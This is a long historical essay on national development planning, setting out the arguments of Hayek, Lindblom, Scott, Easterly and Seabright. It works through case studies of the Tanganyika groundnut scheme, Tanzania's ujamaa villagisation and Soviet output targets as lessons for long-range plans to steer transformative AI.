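# Long-range plans for steering transformative AI and the record of development planning

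## Development planning, AI roadmaps and the case against central plans

A national development plan is a government's written programme for changing its whole economy over a fixed period, usually three to ten years. A typical plan sets a growth target, divides public investment among farming, industry, transport and schools, and estimates what farms and factories will produce if all goes well. After the Second World War, governments in Asia, Africa, Latin America and Europe wrote such plans, many of them with foreign aid in mind. Many fell far short of their targets, and economists, political scientists and anthropologists have argued ever since about why.

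That argument now matters to people who work on artificial intelligence. Some of them expect transformative AI, meaning AI whose effects on society would be comparable to those of the industrial revolution, and want governments and companies to plan how to steer its arrival. An AI roadmap sets out a sequence of steps, over many years, towards a chosen end, and covers such matters as who should build the most capable systems, how fast, and under what checks. One example is AI 2040, which lays out a route to superintelligence, or AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every task. Like development planners before them, roadmap writers have to commit people and money now based on beliefs about a society that the plan itself will change.

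### MIRI's 2013 inquiry

The worry predates the current roadmaps. In 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the long-term risks of AI, asked how well people can plan for future decades and what predicts success. It commissioned Jonah Sinick to examine past attempts and promised beforehand to publish all the correspondence.

Sinick concluded that *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 study of population and resource depletion, contained no significant prediction that had turned out wrong, though many people remember it as a failed prophecy of doom. Sinick had roughly that impression before reading the book, but found that its central claim was conditional (if resource use keeps growing exponentially, collapse is likely by 2100). The Swedish scientist Svante Arrhenius modelled how carbon dioxide warms the Earth surprisingly well, but he badly underestimated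 how fast emissions would grow and expected warming to benefit humanity. Anyone who had burned more coal because of that forecast would probably have done harm. The mathematician Norbert Wiener expected automation to cause an economic crisis far worse than the Great Depression. Sinick thought that Wiener had relied too heavily on one big idea and had hardly revised it as evidence came in.

MIRI published after only a few cases and said that it could not yet draw confident conclusions. The cases are also mostly about forecasting. Arrhenius and Wiener never had to direct thousands of officials, so their cases offer evidence about whether people can foresee the future but little about whether an organisation can carry out its decisions. Sinick looked at one very large state programme, China's one-child policy, but set it aside because working out even whether its effects were good or bad would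 have taken many hours. Development plans are useful here because they required both foresight and execution, and because outsiders kept records of how they did.

### How development plans spread

The standard early survey is *Development Planning* (1965), by the World Bank economist Albert Waterston. Waterston used a fairly strict definition. According to a 1971 Spanish summary of the French edition, *La planification du développement*, he considered a country to be planning its development when it deliberately and continuously tried to speed up its economic and social growth and to correct the structural conditions that stood in the way. That excludes the planning Sweden and the Netherlands used to fight the slump of the 1930s, since those governments wanted to stimulate demand and keep people in work without remaking the economy.

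The Soviet Union was the first country to plan in Waterston's sense, with its five-year plan of 1929. In the 1930s M. Visvesvaraya proposed a ten-year plan to double India's income. France led Western Europe in planning after the Second World War, and American aid under the Marshall Plan of 1948 encouraged others to follow. The Colombo Plan of 1950 encouraged planning in South and South-East Asia. By the mid-1960s the United States and West Germany were the only industrial countries without a national development plan.

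The plans varied widely in how binding they were. In the socialist countries, a central authority set output, its distribution and prices by order. In the mixed economies, the plan bound at most the public sector, and the government tried to persuade everyone else to follow it. These governments usually started with separate public projects, moved on to a plan for all public investment, and then attempted a comprehensive plan with a growth target for the whole economy.

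Governments wanted plans partly for reasons that had little to do with carrying them out. Waterston compared the plan to the flag and the national anthem as a symbol of sovereignty, and the United Nations Economic Commission for Africa (UNECA) describes the plans of the 1950s and 1960s in much the same way. Donors also preferred to lend to countries that had a plan, so some countries produced one for the donors. Ghana, Nigeria and Tanganyika all drew up plans on the assumption that half of the investment would come from abroad.

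### How often governments carried them out

According to the Spanish summary, Waterston concluded that planning had done much to help poor countries develop but had failed at least as often as it had succeeded. The United Nations reported in *Implementation of Development Plans* (1967) that a great many developing countries had drawn up plans, but comparatively few had had much success in reaching their targets.

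The failures named in the headings of Waterston's chapter on implementation include underspending, delays, high costs, inferior construction, low yields and unused capacity. The causes Waterston lists are equally mundane: governments spread resources over too many projects, prepared the projects badly, and supervised the engineering poorly. Some also set targets far beyond their means, and Waterston's example is Venezuela's 1963 plan, which aimed for growth of 8 per cent a year. The underlying problem was that governments tended to treat writing a plan and carrying it out as separate jobs. A 1966 article in the IMF's *Finance and Development* on the World Bank's study reports that most countries ran into the same problems and made the same mistakes. Because the failures were so similar, the writers of a new kind of plan can learn from them.

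The United Nations gave three reasons, though, why missed targets are a crude measure. Some plans failed through bad luck, such as a run of poor harvests, a fall in world prices, or aid that never came. Other plans included goals that the government had no power to achieve. Most farming and industry in these countries was in private hands, so comprehensive plans contained many figures that were only forecasts of what private people would do, and over time officials came to treat these forecasts as targets. Finally, some governments never meant the plan to guide action and had just asked a few technicians to write down a political position. Yet the United Nations found that results were generally disappointing even where governments planned only for the public sector, which they controlled.

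The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, in *If Planning is Everything, Maybe it's Nothing* (1973), defined planning as control of the future by present acts, so an attempt to plan that does not control the future is not planning. By that standard "planning fails everywhere it has been tried", and Wildavsky included France and Japan, whose economies were growing fast but did not follow their plans. The standard seems too strict to be much use as a verdict, because a government can miss every number in its plan and still leave the country better off than it would have been without the plan. But the definition makes clear, as softer ones do not, that a planner needs both knowledge of what causes what and enough power to make other people act differently.

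Development planning lost favour in the 1970s and 1980s, partly because it seemed not to have worked, but it later came back. UNECA, drawing on work by Chimhowu, Hulme and Munro, reports that the number of countries with a national development plan rose from 62 in 2006 to 134 in 2018. So the people with the longest experience of such plans did not, on the whole, decide to stop making them.

### Hayek and dispersed knowledge

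In the best-known argument against central plans, *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Friedrich Hayek (1945) wrote that no single mind ever has all the information a central planner would need. That information exists only as scattered, incomplete and often contradictory pieces held by separate people. Hayek accepted that if one mind did know all the resources in an economy, all the techniques and everything people wanted, finding the best use of the resources would be a problem of pure logic. Economists had already worked out the solution, which is that the rate at which one good can replace another at the margin must be the same in every use. Otherwise, someone could gain by moving goods from one use to another. The dispute over planning is therefore about whether one authority or many individuals should plan, and the answer depends on which arrangement makes fuller use of what people know.

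Hayek conceded that a body of well-chosen experts might do best with scientific knowledge, but he argued that a great deal of useful knowledge concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper makes a living by knowing which tramp steamers are about to sail half empty. A manager knows that a certain machine is standing idle, or that a certain worker could be doing something harder. Hayek thought such people could not simply report what they know to central planners, because planners can only take in reports as statistics. Statisticians lump together things that differ in location and quality, and the right decision may depend on exactly those differences. The totals also hide the small daily adjustments that keep output steady from year to year, such as one supplier stepping in as soon as another fails to deliver.

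This argument depends largely on change. Hayek wrote that the planner's task would be much less formidable if a government could set a detailed long-term plan and stick to it. But economic problems arise only because things change, he argued, and the people nearest a change notice it first.

Leaving decisions to the "man on the spot" solves only half of the problem, since that person does not know what is going on elsewhere. Hayek thought prices conveyed what he needed to know. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and everyone who uses tin starts to use less. Almost none of them need to know whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for the metal.

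Hayek's argument is strongest against detailed, long-range plans concerned with fast-changing local facts. It is much weaker against general rules or programmes that rest mainly on scientific knowledge. His remedy also depends on prices, and harm to third parties has no price unless somebody gives it one, so the remedy offers less where a plan is meant to prevent such harm. People also disagree about whether sufficiently capable AI could itself collect and use the scattered knowledge.

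### Lindblom and small steps

Charles Lindblom, a political scientist at Yale, came to a similar distrust of grand designs by watching how officials make policy. "The Science of 'Muddling Through'" (1959) contrasts two methods. Under the "root" method, officials first settle their values, then list every possible policy, use theory to work out all the consequences, and choose the best. Textbooks recommended this method, but Lindblom thought nobody could follow it for complex problems, because officials lack the information, the time and an agreed ranking of values. Under the "branch" method, officials compare a few policies that differ only slightly from the present one, pick one, see what happens, and repeat the process.

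Lindblom's case for the branch method is mostly about error. An official who takes a small step can draw on the results of earlier, similar steps, test a prediction against the outcome, and usually undo a mistake fairly quickly. A long plan gives up these advantages. Wildavsky explained that in such a plan the consequences of each action become the basis for the next, so every error in prediction grows as it passes into later decisions. For example, if a plan has ten steps, each dependent on the one before and each with a 90 per cent chance of turning out as predicted, the chance that the whole plan runs as written is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 per cent.

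Lindblom admitted that small steps have a drawback, since officials who consider only policies close to the present one may miss an excellent policy that is further from it. The method also depends on mistakes being survivable and on their results showing up in time to correct them. The case for trial and error is much less clear where a single step could do irreversible damage.

### Scott and legibility

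In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the anthropologist and political scientist James Scott shifted attention from the economy to the state. The book is about legibility, which is how far a central authority can see, count and compare what it governs. States have increased legibility by standardising weights and measures, surveying land and giving people surnames. Scott illustrates the process with German scientific forestry. Eighteenth-century officials wanted to know what timber they had, but the old mixed forests were hard to map and fell, so they gradually replaced them with trees in straight rows. The new forests made more money for a while, but they lacked some of what had kept the old ones healthy, including resistance to certain diseases.

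Scott did not think that legibility was a disaster in itself, and named four conditions that have to come together to produce one:

- an administrative ordering of nature and society, through maps, registers and other simplifications;
- a "high-modernist" ideology, meaning great confidence that experts can redesign social life on scientific lines;
- an authoritarian state that is willing and able to use force to carry out the design;
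- a civil society too weak to resist.

Every modern government meets the first condition, and many people in democracies have shared the ideology. The last two conditions turn a bad design into a catastrophe because they remove the people who would otherwise have stopped it or made it workable.

Scott argues that the designers overlook *metis*, a Greek word he uses for practical knowledge of particular places, people and tasks that is hard to write down or pass on to central planners. Formal schemes always depend on this knowledge. For example, workers can nearly halt a factory by following the rulebook exactly, because the rulebook never fully described how they did the job. Scott therefore advises planners, much as Lindblom does, to take small steps, prefer reversible ones, and expect surprises.

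The economist J. Bradford DeLong (1999), in *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots*, wrote that any economist would read Scott's book as the final stage of the Austrian school's long fight, under Hayek, against central planning. But Scott differed from Hayek in holding that large markets also flatten local variety and that the state sometimes defends it. Hayek worried that planners waste local knowledge, while Scott worried that they destroy it, so that nobody can use it afterward, even through a market.

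### Easterly's planners and searchers

William Easterly, a former World Bank economist, applied a related argument to foreign aid in *The White Man's Burden* (2006). In Easterly's terms, planners treat poverty as an engineering problem to which they already have the answer. They decide what to supply, apply one blueprint everywhere, and raise expectations without anyone being answerable for the result. Easterly contrasts them with searchers, who assume they do not know the answer, try things, find out whether the people they serve are satisfied, and gain or lose accordingly. One of his examples is a scheme in Malawi that sold subsidised mosquito nets to mothers through rural clinics. The nurse kept a few cents from each sale and so had a reason to keep the nets in stock.

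Hayek argued that a central board lacks information it would like to have. Easterly adds an argument about incentives. An aid agency may have little reason to want such information, because the poor people who know whether a project worked cannot vote out the agency's managers or take their money elsewhere. The agency could therefore have excellent data and still not change what it does.

### Seabright's reply

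The economist Paul Seabright responded sharply to Scott's book in a review of *Seeing Like a State* for the London Review of Books, which opened with the story of a vineyard. In the early 1970s a wealthy couple with no winemaking experience bought land in the Languedoc, and two professors told them that it had a theoretically ideal microclimate. They followed the textbook, and a leading guide compared their first declared vintage, the 1978, to Château Lafite. Nobody Seabright told this story to expected it to end well. People enjoy stories in which book learning fails, but they forget that preference as soon as their child is ill or they have to board a plane.

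Seabright's main charge was that Scott treated two claims as one. The first is that certain schemes failed because their designers mistook visual neatness for success. Seabright found this compelling, and cited an Ethiopian resettlement village where a farmer had to move a large, well-built house some twenty feet to line it up with its neighbours. The second is that all systematic plans built on simplification are bound to fail. That is a truism if "fail" means delivering less than their keenest supporters hoped, but if it means that the world would have been better off without them, the claim needs evidence that Scott did not supply. Seabright complained that even on German forestry, Scott never quite said whether the country would have done better without it. Scott's examples also range from Soviet collectivisation to modern scientific agriculture, as if a catastrophe and a mixed success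 shared a flaw. Local knowledge can also do harm. Seabright pointed out that folk wisdom in many poor countries still held that a dirty, rusty sickle would do for cutting an umbilical cord, and that infant mortality fell almost entirely because modern hygiene and public health displaced such beliefs.

The reply is right that someone who collects only failures cannot tell which features caused them, because successes may have had the same features. The evidence on infant mortality is much weightier than the vineyard, which is another well-chosen story. Nor is the vineyard a clean case of theory beating local knowledge, since the professors were advising on one particular piece of land, and a mistake would have cost one couple their money. Seabright came to the moderate conclusion that people need to understand both the strengths and the limits of systematic knowledge, and that a general lament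 about planning helps with neither. The review does not address Scott's narrower claim that the worst outcomes require a state that can force a plan on people who cannot object.

### Four ways for a plan to fail

These writers' arguments suggest four specific ways a plan can fail, and the history of a particular plan can show whether each one occurred. Many plans have failed for reasons that have little to do with these arguments, such as bad luck, badly prepared projects, or a government with no power over the people it was planning for.

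Lost local knowledge means that a plan leaves out practical knowledge of particular places, people and tasks, or that carrying out the plan destroys that knowledge. A plan's failure fits this description only if somebody close to the work knew better at the time, or had known better before the planners arrived. If nobody anywhere knew better, the failure came from ignorance, and consulting more widely would not have prevented it.

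A plan can draw on all the available local knowledge and still meet unforeseen adaptation, meaning a response that the planners did not expect from the people it governs or from its surroundings. In Wildavsky's example, farmers will not plant the crops that the plan calls for if the price is too low. Pests, markets and rival governments can respond as well. These responses are hard to guard against because they do not exist until the plan does, so a survey beforehand will not find them.

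Feedback is blocked when news of failure does not reach the people who can change the plan, or reaches them but does not lead them to act. These two problems need different remedies. Better reporting helps a minister whose subordinates are hiding the truth, but not an agency of the kind Easterly describes, which can read accurate reports and carry on because nobody is penalized for ignoring them. Blocked feedback also makes every other failure last longer, since a plan that nobody corrects will keep losing local knowledge and provoking responses until the money runs out.

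An outdated premise is an assumption that was reasonable when a plan was made and has since become false, but that the plan still relies on. The term excludes assumptions that were wrong from the start, and a shock alone does not qualify. For example, if the world price of copper collapses, a government that had budgeted for copper revenue has had bad luck. If its plan still allocates that revenue two years later, the plan rests on an outdated premise.

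## The groundnut scheme and the planned villages of Tanzania

Tanzania had two very large farming schemes within thirty years, and critics of planning often cite both as cases of lost local knowledge. The British government began the first in 1947, when it ruled the mainland as Tanganyika, and tried to grow groundnuts (peanuts) on millions of acres of bush. The independent government carried out the second between 1973 and 1976, forcing millions of farmers to move into planned villages. If lost local knowledge is the right explanation, it should be possible to say who knew better and why the planners did not use what those people knew.

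### A nine-week survey

Britain was badly short of fats in 1946. Frank Samuel ran the United Africa Company, a trading firm owned by the margarine and soap maker Unilever. On a flight over Tanganyika he saw what looked like endless empty bush, and in March he proposed that the British state clear 2.5 million acres of it and farm the land by machine. Ministers sent a mission to investigate. *Environment, Memory, and the Groundnut Scheme* (Esselborn, 2013) describes the mission's leader, John Wakefield, as an agronomist with 18 years' experience in Tanganyika. But the team spent only nine weeks in Africa, covering 10,000 miles by air and 3,000 by road and rail.

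Wakefield's team came back with a bigger plan than Samuel's. They wanted to clear 3.21 million acres, about the size of Connecticut, and divide them into 107 units of 30,000 acres each, most of them in Tanganyika. They estimated the capital cost at £24 million and expected more than 600,000 tons of nuts a year. The first 150,000 acres were to be ready in 1947 and another 450,000 in 1948.

Ministers did show some caution. They cut the mission's yield estimate from 850 pounds an acre to 750, as a defender of the scheme later reminded the House of Commons (Hansard, 1950). According to the official account in *Government Adoption of the Scheme*, the White Paper of February 1947 promised "continuous review in the light of fresh information", and ministers accepted that they might have to change the plan radically.

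The planners then made a useful review very difficult. They decided against a pilot project, a choice the Labour MP Ian Mikardo was still defending in 1950, when he said that nobody could learn much about farming 100,000 acres "by digging up a single cabbage patch". Instructions from the Ministry of Food also stopped the managing agent from switching to experiments and pilot schemes. Alan Lennox-Boyd, speaking for the Opposition, attributed this to a report by Parliament's Public Accounts Committee (Hansard, 1950). He was attacking the government, but the committee had members from both sides.

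### Rain, soil and tractors at Kongwa

The United Africa Company managed the first year's work and started at Kongwa, a dry area in the centre of the country that it could easily link to the railway. Local people knew the area as the "country of perpetual drought", Esselborn reports, and the governor of Tanganyika explicitly advised against it. A missionary had tried to farm there in 1878 but gave up for lack of water.

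The mission could also have looked at the rainfall records. According to an answer in Hansard (1949), thirteen stations in the surrounding district had by then kept them regularly for ten years, so about seven years of figures existed when Wakefield visited. The Overseas Food Corporation, the state company that took over in April 1948, reported rainfall at its three sites in *The Corporation's First Year and Organisation*. Kongwa's belt received 20 to 25 inches a year, compared with 30 to 35 at Urambo in the west and 30 to 40 at Nachingwea in the south. Esselborn concludes that the mission relied mainly on what it saw from the air and on digging up one fortieth of an acre in a field where Africans were already growing groundnuts.

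The scheme's scientists had a defence of the site. Kongwa's rain falls within four or five months, so the weekly amount in that period is higher than the yearly total suggests. In the 1947–48 season their maize did well while most of the maize on nearby African farms failed. Then a severe drought hit much of the continent. One unit at Kongwa had 12.6 inches of rain in 1948–49, down from 23 the season before, and the crews lost almost all of the latest-sown crops. This was partly bad luck, but the province's records suggested a drought about one year in seven, so a scheme meant to run for decades would have faced several.

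The soil caused as much trouble as the rain. It contained so much clay and quartz that it baked almost as hard as concrete in the dry season and wore out a standard ploughshare within five hours. Crews harvested 528 pounds an acre of the first crop and left an estimated 181 pounds an acre in the ground. They eventually stopped working the soil in the dry season, which African farmers had always avoided doing and Europeans had called them lazy for.

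Clearing the bush required heavy tractors, which the managers bought second-hand from all over the world. Many broke down before they reached the fields. In March 1948, Kongwa had 289 heavy tractors, of which 81 were fit for use. The managers also had Sherman tanks converted into tractors, but these cost more to run than the bulldozers they replaced. Spare parts and fuel had to come through a badly congested port at Dar es Salaam, and the big repair workshops took much longer to build than planned.

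Time's *Great Britain Groundnuts on the Rocks* reported the harvest of 1949, and the geographer Jätzold, in *Die Nachwirkungen des fehlgeschlagenen Erdnuss-Projekts in Ostafrika*, later estimated the total area cleared. Set against the plan, the results look like this:

| | Plan | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Acres planted in the first season | 150,000 | about 7,500 |
| Acres planted by the second season | 600,000 | 49,620 |
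| Harvest in 1949 | 227,676 tons | 2,150 tons |
| Groundnuts per acre, first harvest | 750 lb | 528 lb |
| Total acres cleared | 3.21 million | about 175,000 |
| Money | £24 million invested | about £36 million written off |

More than half of the 7,500 acres were open grassland that hardly needed clearing, so even that figure overstates what the scheme achieved. Over its whole life, the scheme bought more groundnuts for seed than it harvested. A working party in 1950 found that the crops cost six times what they were worth, according to History Today's *Britain Abandons the Groundnuts Scheme*, and the government abandoned the original plan in January 1951. By 1955 farming had stopped on nearly nine-tenths of the cleared land because it was so unsuitable.

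### Frankel's critique

The economist S. Herbert Frankel went to Kongwa with the 1950 working party and published two articles in The Times that October. In Esselborn's summary, Frankel was less interested in the blunders than in the reasoning behind the scheme. He was surprised that anyone would bet everything on maximum size, because economists generally regarded farming as the kind of business that gains least from size. He also criticised the planners for deciding to mechanise everything without asking whether people could do some of the work more cheaply.

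This argument is about relative costs. A tractor may save money in a country with high wages, good roads and a mechanic in every town. In southern Tanganyika wages were low, and tractors needed a port, a railway, workshops and foreign mechanics before they could plough. Frankel accepted that large-scale industrial farming might be a good idea in general, but that did not justify it in southern Tanganyika.

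If Frankel was right, a wetter site would not have saved the scheme. The evidence mostly supports him. Jätzold found that clearing had cost up to ten times the estimate, and the Corporation itself concluded that machines could clear the land but not "at an economic cost". The planners also had a warning from their own team, which they sent to North America in 1946 to look at equipment. The team reported that American groundnut growers often preferred mules to tractors and kept their fields fairly small.

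In 1981 the economists J. S. Hogendorn and K. M. Scott built on Frankel's work and argued that the basic error was to disregard Nigeria. West African farmers already grew groundnuts, and Hogendorn and Scott thought better incentives and moderate spending on transport would have led them to grow what Britain needed at much lower cost. No one tried this on the necessary scale, so whether it would have worked remains a guess, but it would have put far less money at risk.

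### Who knew, and why it made no difference

Residents, officials and specialists had knowledge that the planners lacked. Residents and the governor knew that Kongwa was dry, and the rain gauges confirmed it. Agronomists at the Colonial Office wrote in 1946 that it would be almost impossible to find very large blocks of land uniform enough for machines. Specialists also feared that vast fields of a single crop would spread rosette, a virus disease of groundnuts. Rosette became so common at Urambo that from 1953 the authorities banned groundnuts there for several years. In *Imperialism and development*, a recent history of the scheme, Westcott concludes that politics drove it forward "despite the gravest doubts of agriculturalists and economists".

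So the groundnut scheme is a rather poor illustration of Hayek's argument about knowledge that statistics leave out. The planners could have used rainfall records, which are statistics, and the governor's advice, which was easy to understand, but they ignored both. The government had put the Ministry of Food in charge and deliberately bypassed the Tanganyika administration and the Colonial Office, which it considered too slow, and so excluded the officials most likely to object.

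Farmers' knowledge was harder to obtain, also because of the planners' choices. They preferred land that was "uninhabited, tsetse-infected and waterless" (the tsetse fly carries sleeping sickness) because they did not want to negotiate with people who were already using it, so few farmers remained there to consult. The historian Helge Kjekshus argued that colonial rule had emptied much of this land, since war and imported diseases killed many of the people and cattle that had kept the bush and the fly in check. If so, some of the relevant knowledge had been lost a generation or two before Samuel's flight.

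Nobody seems to have known what it would cost to clear this kind of bush with heavy machines, because nobody had tried it on this scale, so more consultation would not have helped much. A pilot of a few hundred acres probably would have helped, since the soil wore out ploughshares as quickly on a small field as on a large one.

### Bad news and the fat shortage

The early results could have served as a pilot if ministers had been willing to act on them. By the end of 1947, 5 per cent of that year's planned clearing was done and spending was double the expected level, but an official review found no more reason for doubt than a year earlier. In July 1948 John Strachey, the Minister of Food, told the Commons that the scheme was "substantially more sound and profitable" than first estimated. All the heads of department in Africa sent their commander a memorandum complaining that they had neither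 decisions nor a policy on which to base a plan, but Lennox-Boyd said that Parliament heard nothing of it. Employees joked about "political sunflower", which they thought managers planted mainly to increase the reported acreage. The joke was a little unfair, because sunflowers were easier to grow on rough new land and helped to smother the weeds.

After its first annual report, the Overseas Food Corporation circulated a strictly confidential *Memorandum on East African Groundnut Scheme*, which said that the results called "into question the whole basis of the Scheme". By then the people in charge knew the scheme was in trouble, but Esselborn writes that Strachey and the managers concentrated on hiding the full extent of it until after the election of February 1950.

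The case for hurrying had also weakened. The ministry's most senior official told the Public Accounts Committee that he had realised in late 1948 that the fat shortage would be less severe than he had feared. By then the government had lent about half of the roughly £34 million that it would lend by the time he gave evidence. But the plan's premise was only partly outdated. In March 1949 Strachey could still point out that Britain was paying £51 a ton for West African groundnuts, when the plan had assumed £30.

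### From tenants to compulsory villages

For a few years, the officials who inherited the land applied the lesson by testing crops on a small scale. They also leased plots of 10 to 50 acres to African tenants, who received help with ploughing but had to follow a detailed crop programme under close supervision. The tenants disliked the low returns and the interference, and more than half of those at Nachingwea left within a year. In 1961 the World Bank called the groundnut scheme an expensive but "salutary" demonstration of the need for research before radical changes in tropical farming.

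Independent Tanganyika nevertheless took the tenant farms as a model. Its 1964 five-year plan proposed to modernise farming quickly by resettling farmers, and by 1966 seven of the 23 official settlements stood on old groundnut land. In 1967 TANU, the ruling party, called on people to form *ujamaa* ("familyhood") villages and farm together. Joining was voluntary at first. *Self-Reliance and the State* (Lal 2014) dates the start of compulsory resettlement to 1973, when the party decided that everyone in the countryside must live in a permanent, planned village by 1976. Communal farming officially remained voluntary. By mid-1974 about 2.6 million of some 10 million peasants belonged to *ujamaa* villages.

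President Julius Nyerere's government said it could bring clean water, clinics and primary schools to people only if they lived close together. Mapolu, in a study for the United Nations University, questioned whether these services required large settlements and whether Tanzania could afford them. The government also hoped to raise farm output and, as Esselborn puts it, to bring a scattered population within reach of the state. Estimates of how many people the government moved range from 5 to 9 million. *Nyerere's 'ujamaa' villages as economic development clusters*, an article in the Tanzanian newspaper The Citizen, gives 8 million people and 8,200 villages. In some places officials burned down the old villages so that nobody could go back.

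Before the village campaign, many Tanzanian households lived apart, near the land they farmed. They let plots rest and opened new ones, grew several crops in the same field, or combined crops with cattle. Esselborn describes these methods as often very efficient because people had adapted them to particular places over a long time. Scott found that officials sited many of the new villages along main roads, where the villages were easy to reach and supervise, with little regard for soil, water or firewood. Farmers had to walk a long way to their old fields or start again on poor land near the village, where hundreds of families were trying to farm and graze animals on the same ground.

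A farmer who knows which slope drains badly and which plot needs another year of rest cannot take much of that knowledge to a new place. Officials could not easily have collected it from thousands of villages in three years, even with the best intentions. The villagisation campaign of the 1970s made what people knew largely useless, so it fits the argument about lost local knowledge much better than the groundnut scheme, in which the planners at Kongwa disregarded what people told them.

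Food supplies fell sharply. The shortfall in cereals between 1974 and 1977 was more than a million tons, according to a passage by the historian Martin Meredith reprinted in Far Outliers' *Tanzania's Economic Breakdown, 1970s* (2008). Tanzania spent its foreign currency on imported food and needed more than 200,000 tons of food aid in 1975, along with emergency loans. Mapolu found that after people moved, farm output fell in many cases and rose slightly in only a few.

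### Hyden's uncaptured peasants

In his 1980 book on the campaign, *Beyond Ujamaa in Tanzania*, the political scientist Göran Hyden offered a different explanation, based on what farmers were able to refuse. Staudt explains in a review that Hyden thought it better to ask whether other social classes had managed to "capture" peasants than to ask, as writers on development usually did, how far peasants had been "integrated" into markets and politics.

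Hyden argued that a typical Tanzanian farmer did not need a landlord, an employer or the government in order to eat. The farmer had land, a hoe, the labour of a family, and relatives who would help in a bad year (Hyden called this mutual help the "economy of affection"). But the government needed farmers' crops to feed the towns and earn foreign currency. Farmers who disliked a policy could put little effort into the communal field, grow food only for themselves, or leave.

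The groundnut scheme had already encountered this kind of independence. In some months more than 60 per cent of its African workers left. *What Was Left of the Groundnut Scheme?* (Rizzo, 2006), a study of the labour market around the southern site, suggests that local people took wages when their harvests failed and went home when they could farm again. This exasperated managers, but it was a sensible way to guard against hunger. Many people also resisted resettlement in the 1970s. Officials burned empty houses, presumably because they expected the owners to return.

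Hyden's description of the peasantry as uncaptured is difficult to reconcile with the state moving millions of people in about three years. His account still works if capture means control over what farmers produce and sell, because officials could move a family but could not make it grow a surplus. His account also makes the food figures harder to interpret, since a farmer who kept maize at home or sold it illegally added to the shortage in government stores even if the harvest was good. To the extent that this happened, part of the shortage was caused by unforeseen adaptation rather than by any loss of skill among those farmers.

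### Drought, oil, prices and force

Many people at the time blamed the crisis on drought and disruption in the world economy. The Citizen's *Tanzania in the 1970s* describes a severe drought in 1973 and 1974 and quotes a New York Times report that gave both causes. But Mapolu reports that the economist Andrew Coulson found that rainfall figures for the decade did not support the drought explanation. Both accounts could be partly right, since two dry years can be hard to see in ten years of figures. However, the shortfall lasted until 1977, and a drought that ended in 1974 does not explain the later years very well.

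The jump in oil prices in late 1973 made imports more expensive and used up foreign currency, which helps to explain why Tanzania could not pay for food from abroad. It is less clear why higher oil prices would have made farmers who worked mostly with hoes grow less, although more expensive fuel did make crops harder to transport.

Some of the weakness in farm output may also have predated the campaign. The Citizen's article on the villages says that farm output had been growing for two decades, but another study from the United Nations University found that farm and food output had both stagnated in the 1960s. If the second account is correct, resettlement made an existing problem worse but does not account for the whole gap.

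Prices are the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. The state was the only legal buyer of the main grains and set the price. Farmers who thought it too low had good reason to sell less, whether or not they had been resettled, and this would have caused much the same shortage in government stores. National totals cannot separate the effects of prices and resettlement. A good test would compare districts that faced the same prices but had different amounts of resettlement.

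Forced moves could also have reduced the harvest without any loss of knowledge. A family that has to build a new house and clear a new field will probably lose most of a season, even on excellent soil. If this disruption were the main cause, output should have recovered within a year or two of the move, whereas badly sited villages would have kept harvests low for longer. The length of the shortfall suggests that bad siting was the main cause, but the evidence is weak because officials moved people in different years.

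In *The Arusha Declaration: Ten Years After* (1977), Nyerere admitted that Tanzania was neither socialist nor self-reliant and that farming results had been disappointing. But he still regarded it as a great achievement that most of the rural population had moved house in about three years. The number of people living in villages, like the acreage under sunflowers at Kongwa, was easy for officials to count and report, but it gave Nyerere very little information about whether the villages could feed themselves.

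Before 1973 moving was voluntary, so families who knew that a site had bad soil or too little water could stay where they were. Officials could tell that a site might be bad from how few people came, even without knowing the reasons, although they may not have seen this as useful information. Once moving became compulsory, people settled on bad sites as quickly as on good ones, and the government learned the difference only from the harvests.

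## Output targets in the Soviet Union and grain quotas in Mao's China

Tanzanian officials judged the village campaign largely by results that were easy to count. The Soviet Union ran most of its economy on figures of this kind for about sixty years, and in the late 1950s China's government used them to decide how much grain villagers could keep. In both countries, planners got their figures from people who had good reasons to misstate them.

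### How a Soviet factory received its plan

The Politburo, the Communist Party's top committee, set the Soviet Union's priorities. Planners turned these into production quotas for each ministry and region, and the ministries and regional authorities divided the quotas among factories, farms and offices. Harrison explains in *Forging Success* (2009) that the rewards and reputations of most officials and managers depended on how their results compared with the plan. Quotas for crops and timber were set by weight or volume. Factory quotas were usually set in rubles, at fixed "plan prices", so planners could add tractors, turbines and spare parts together without saying how many of each they wanted.

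Factories and their customers settled the details by bargaining over contracts every year. According to *Plans, Prices, and Corruption* (Harrison and Kim, 2006), sellers were in the stronger position because goods were scarce and they could wait. Customers often paid more than the official price. The reward for meeting a target was close to all or nothing, at least in the simplified version that the paper analyses, so a factory that reached 99 per cent of its plan received little.

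### Hoarding, storming and thick steel

The American economist Joseph Berliner described how Soviet managers tried to meet their targets in *Factory and Manager in the USSR* (1957), which drew on interviews with Soviet emigrants. They hoarded workers, materials and machines in case supplies failed to arrive. They hid some of their capacity so that the next target would be within reach. They "stormed", cramming much of the period's work into its last days. They also employed *tolkachi*, agents who used personal connections to get supplies from other factories. These practices made sense for managers who had to meet a fixed target by a deadline.

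The Hungarian economist János Kornai explained that managers wanted so many supplies because Soviet-type firms had what he called a soft budget constraint, meaning that the state would eventually cover their losses. A firm that cannot go bankrupt has little reason to economise, so every firm asked for as much as it could get. This made shortages worse, which gave managers another reason to hoard.

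Managers also met the measure at the expense of its purpose. Alec Nove, a British specialist on the Soviet economy, noted that Soviet sheet steel was notoriously heavy and thick because factories had to produce a certain number of tons. Sheet glass was too heavy for the same reason. (The famous story of a factory that met its target by making one giant nail seems to have been a joke in the satirical magazine *Krokodil*.)

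Targets in rubles avoided that problem but rewarded factories for raising prices. Suppose a factory has to produce 100,000 rubles' worth of tractors, and the planners expect 100 tractors at 1,000 rubles each. If the factory persuades them that a slightly altered model is worth 1,250 rubles, it can meet the target with 80. Planners could forbid open price rises on existing products, but they had to price new and improved products from the costs that the producer reported. Factories therefore kept changing their products, whether or not the changes were useful to buyers, a practice that Berliner called "simulated" innovation.

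Soviet leaders knew about much of this. According to Harrison and Kim, Stalin's Politburo assumed that the building industry would raise its costs if the investment budget grew, and sometimes limited the budget for that reason. The planners therefore expected this kind of gaming, but could not see how much of it was happening in any particular factory.

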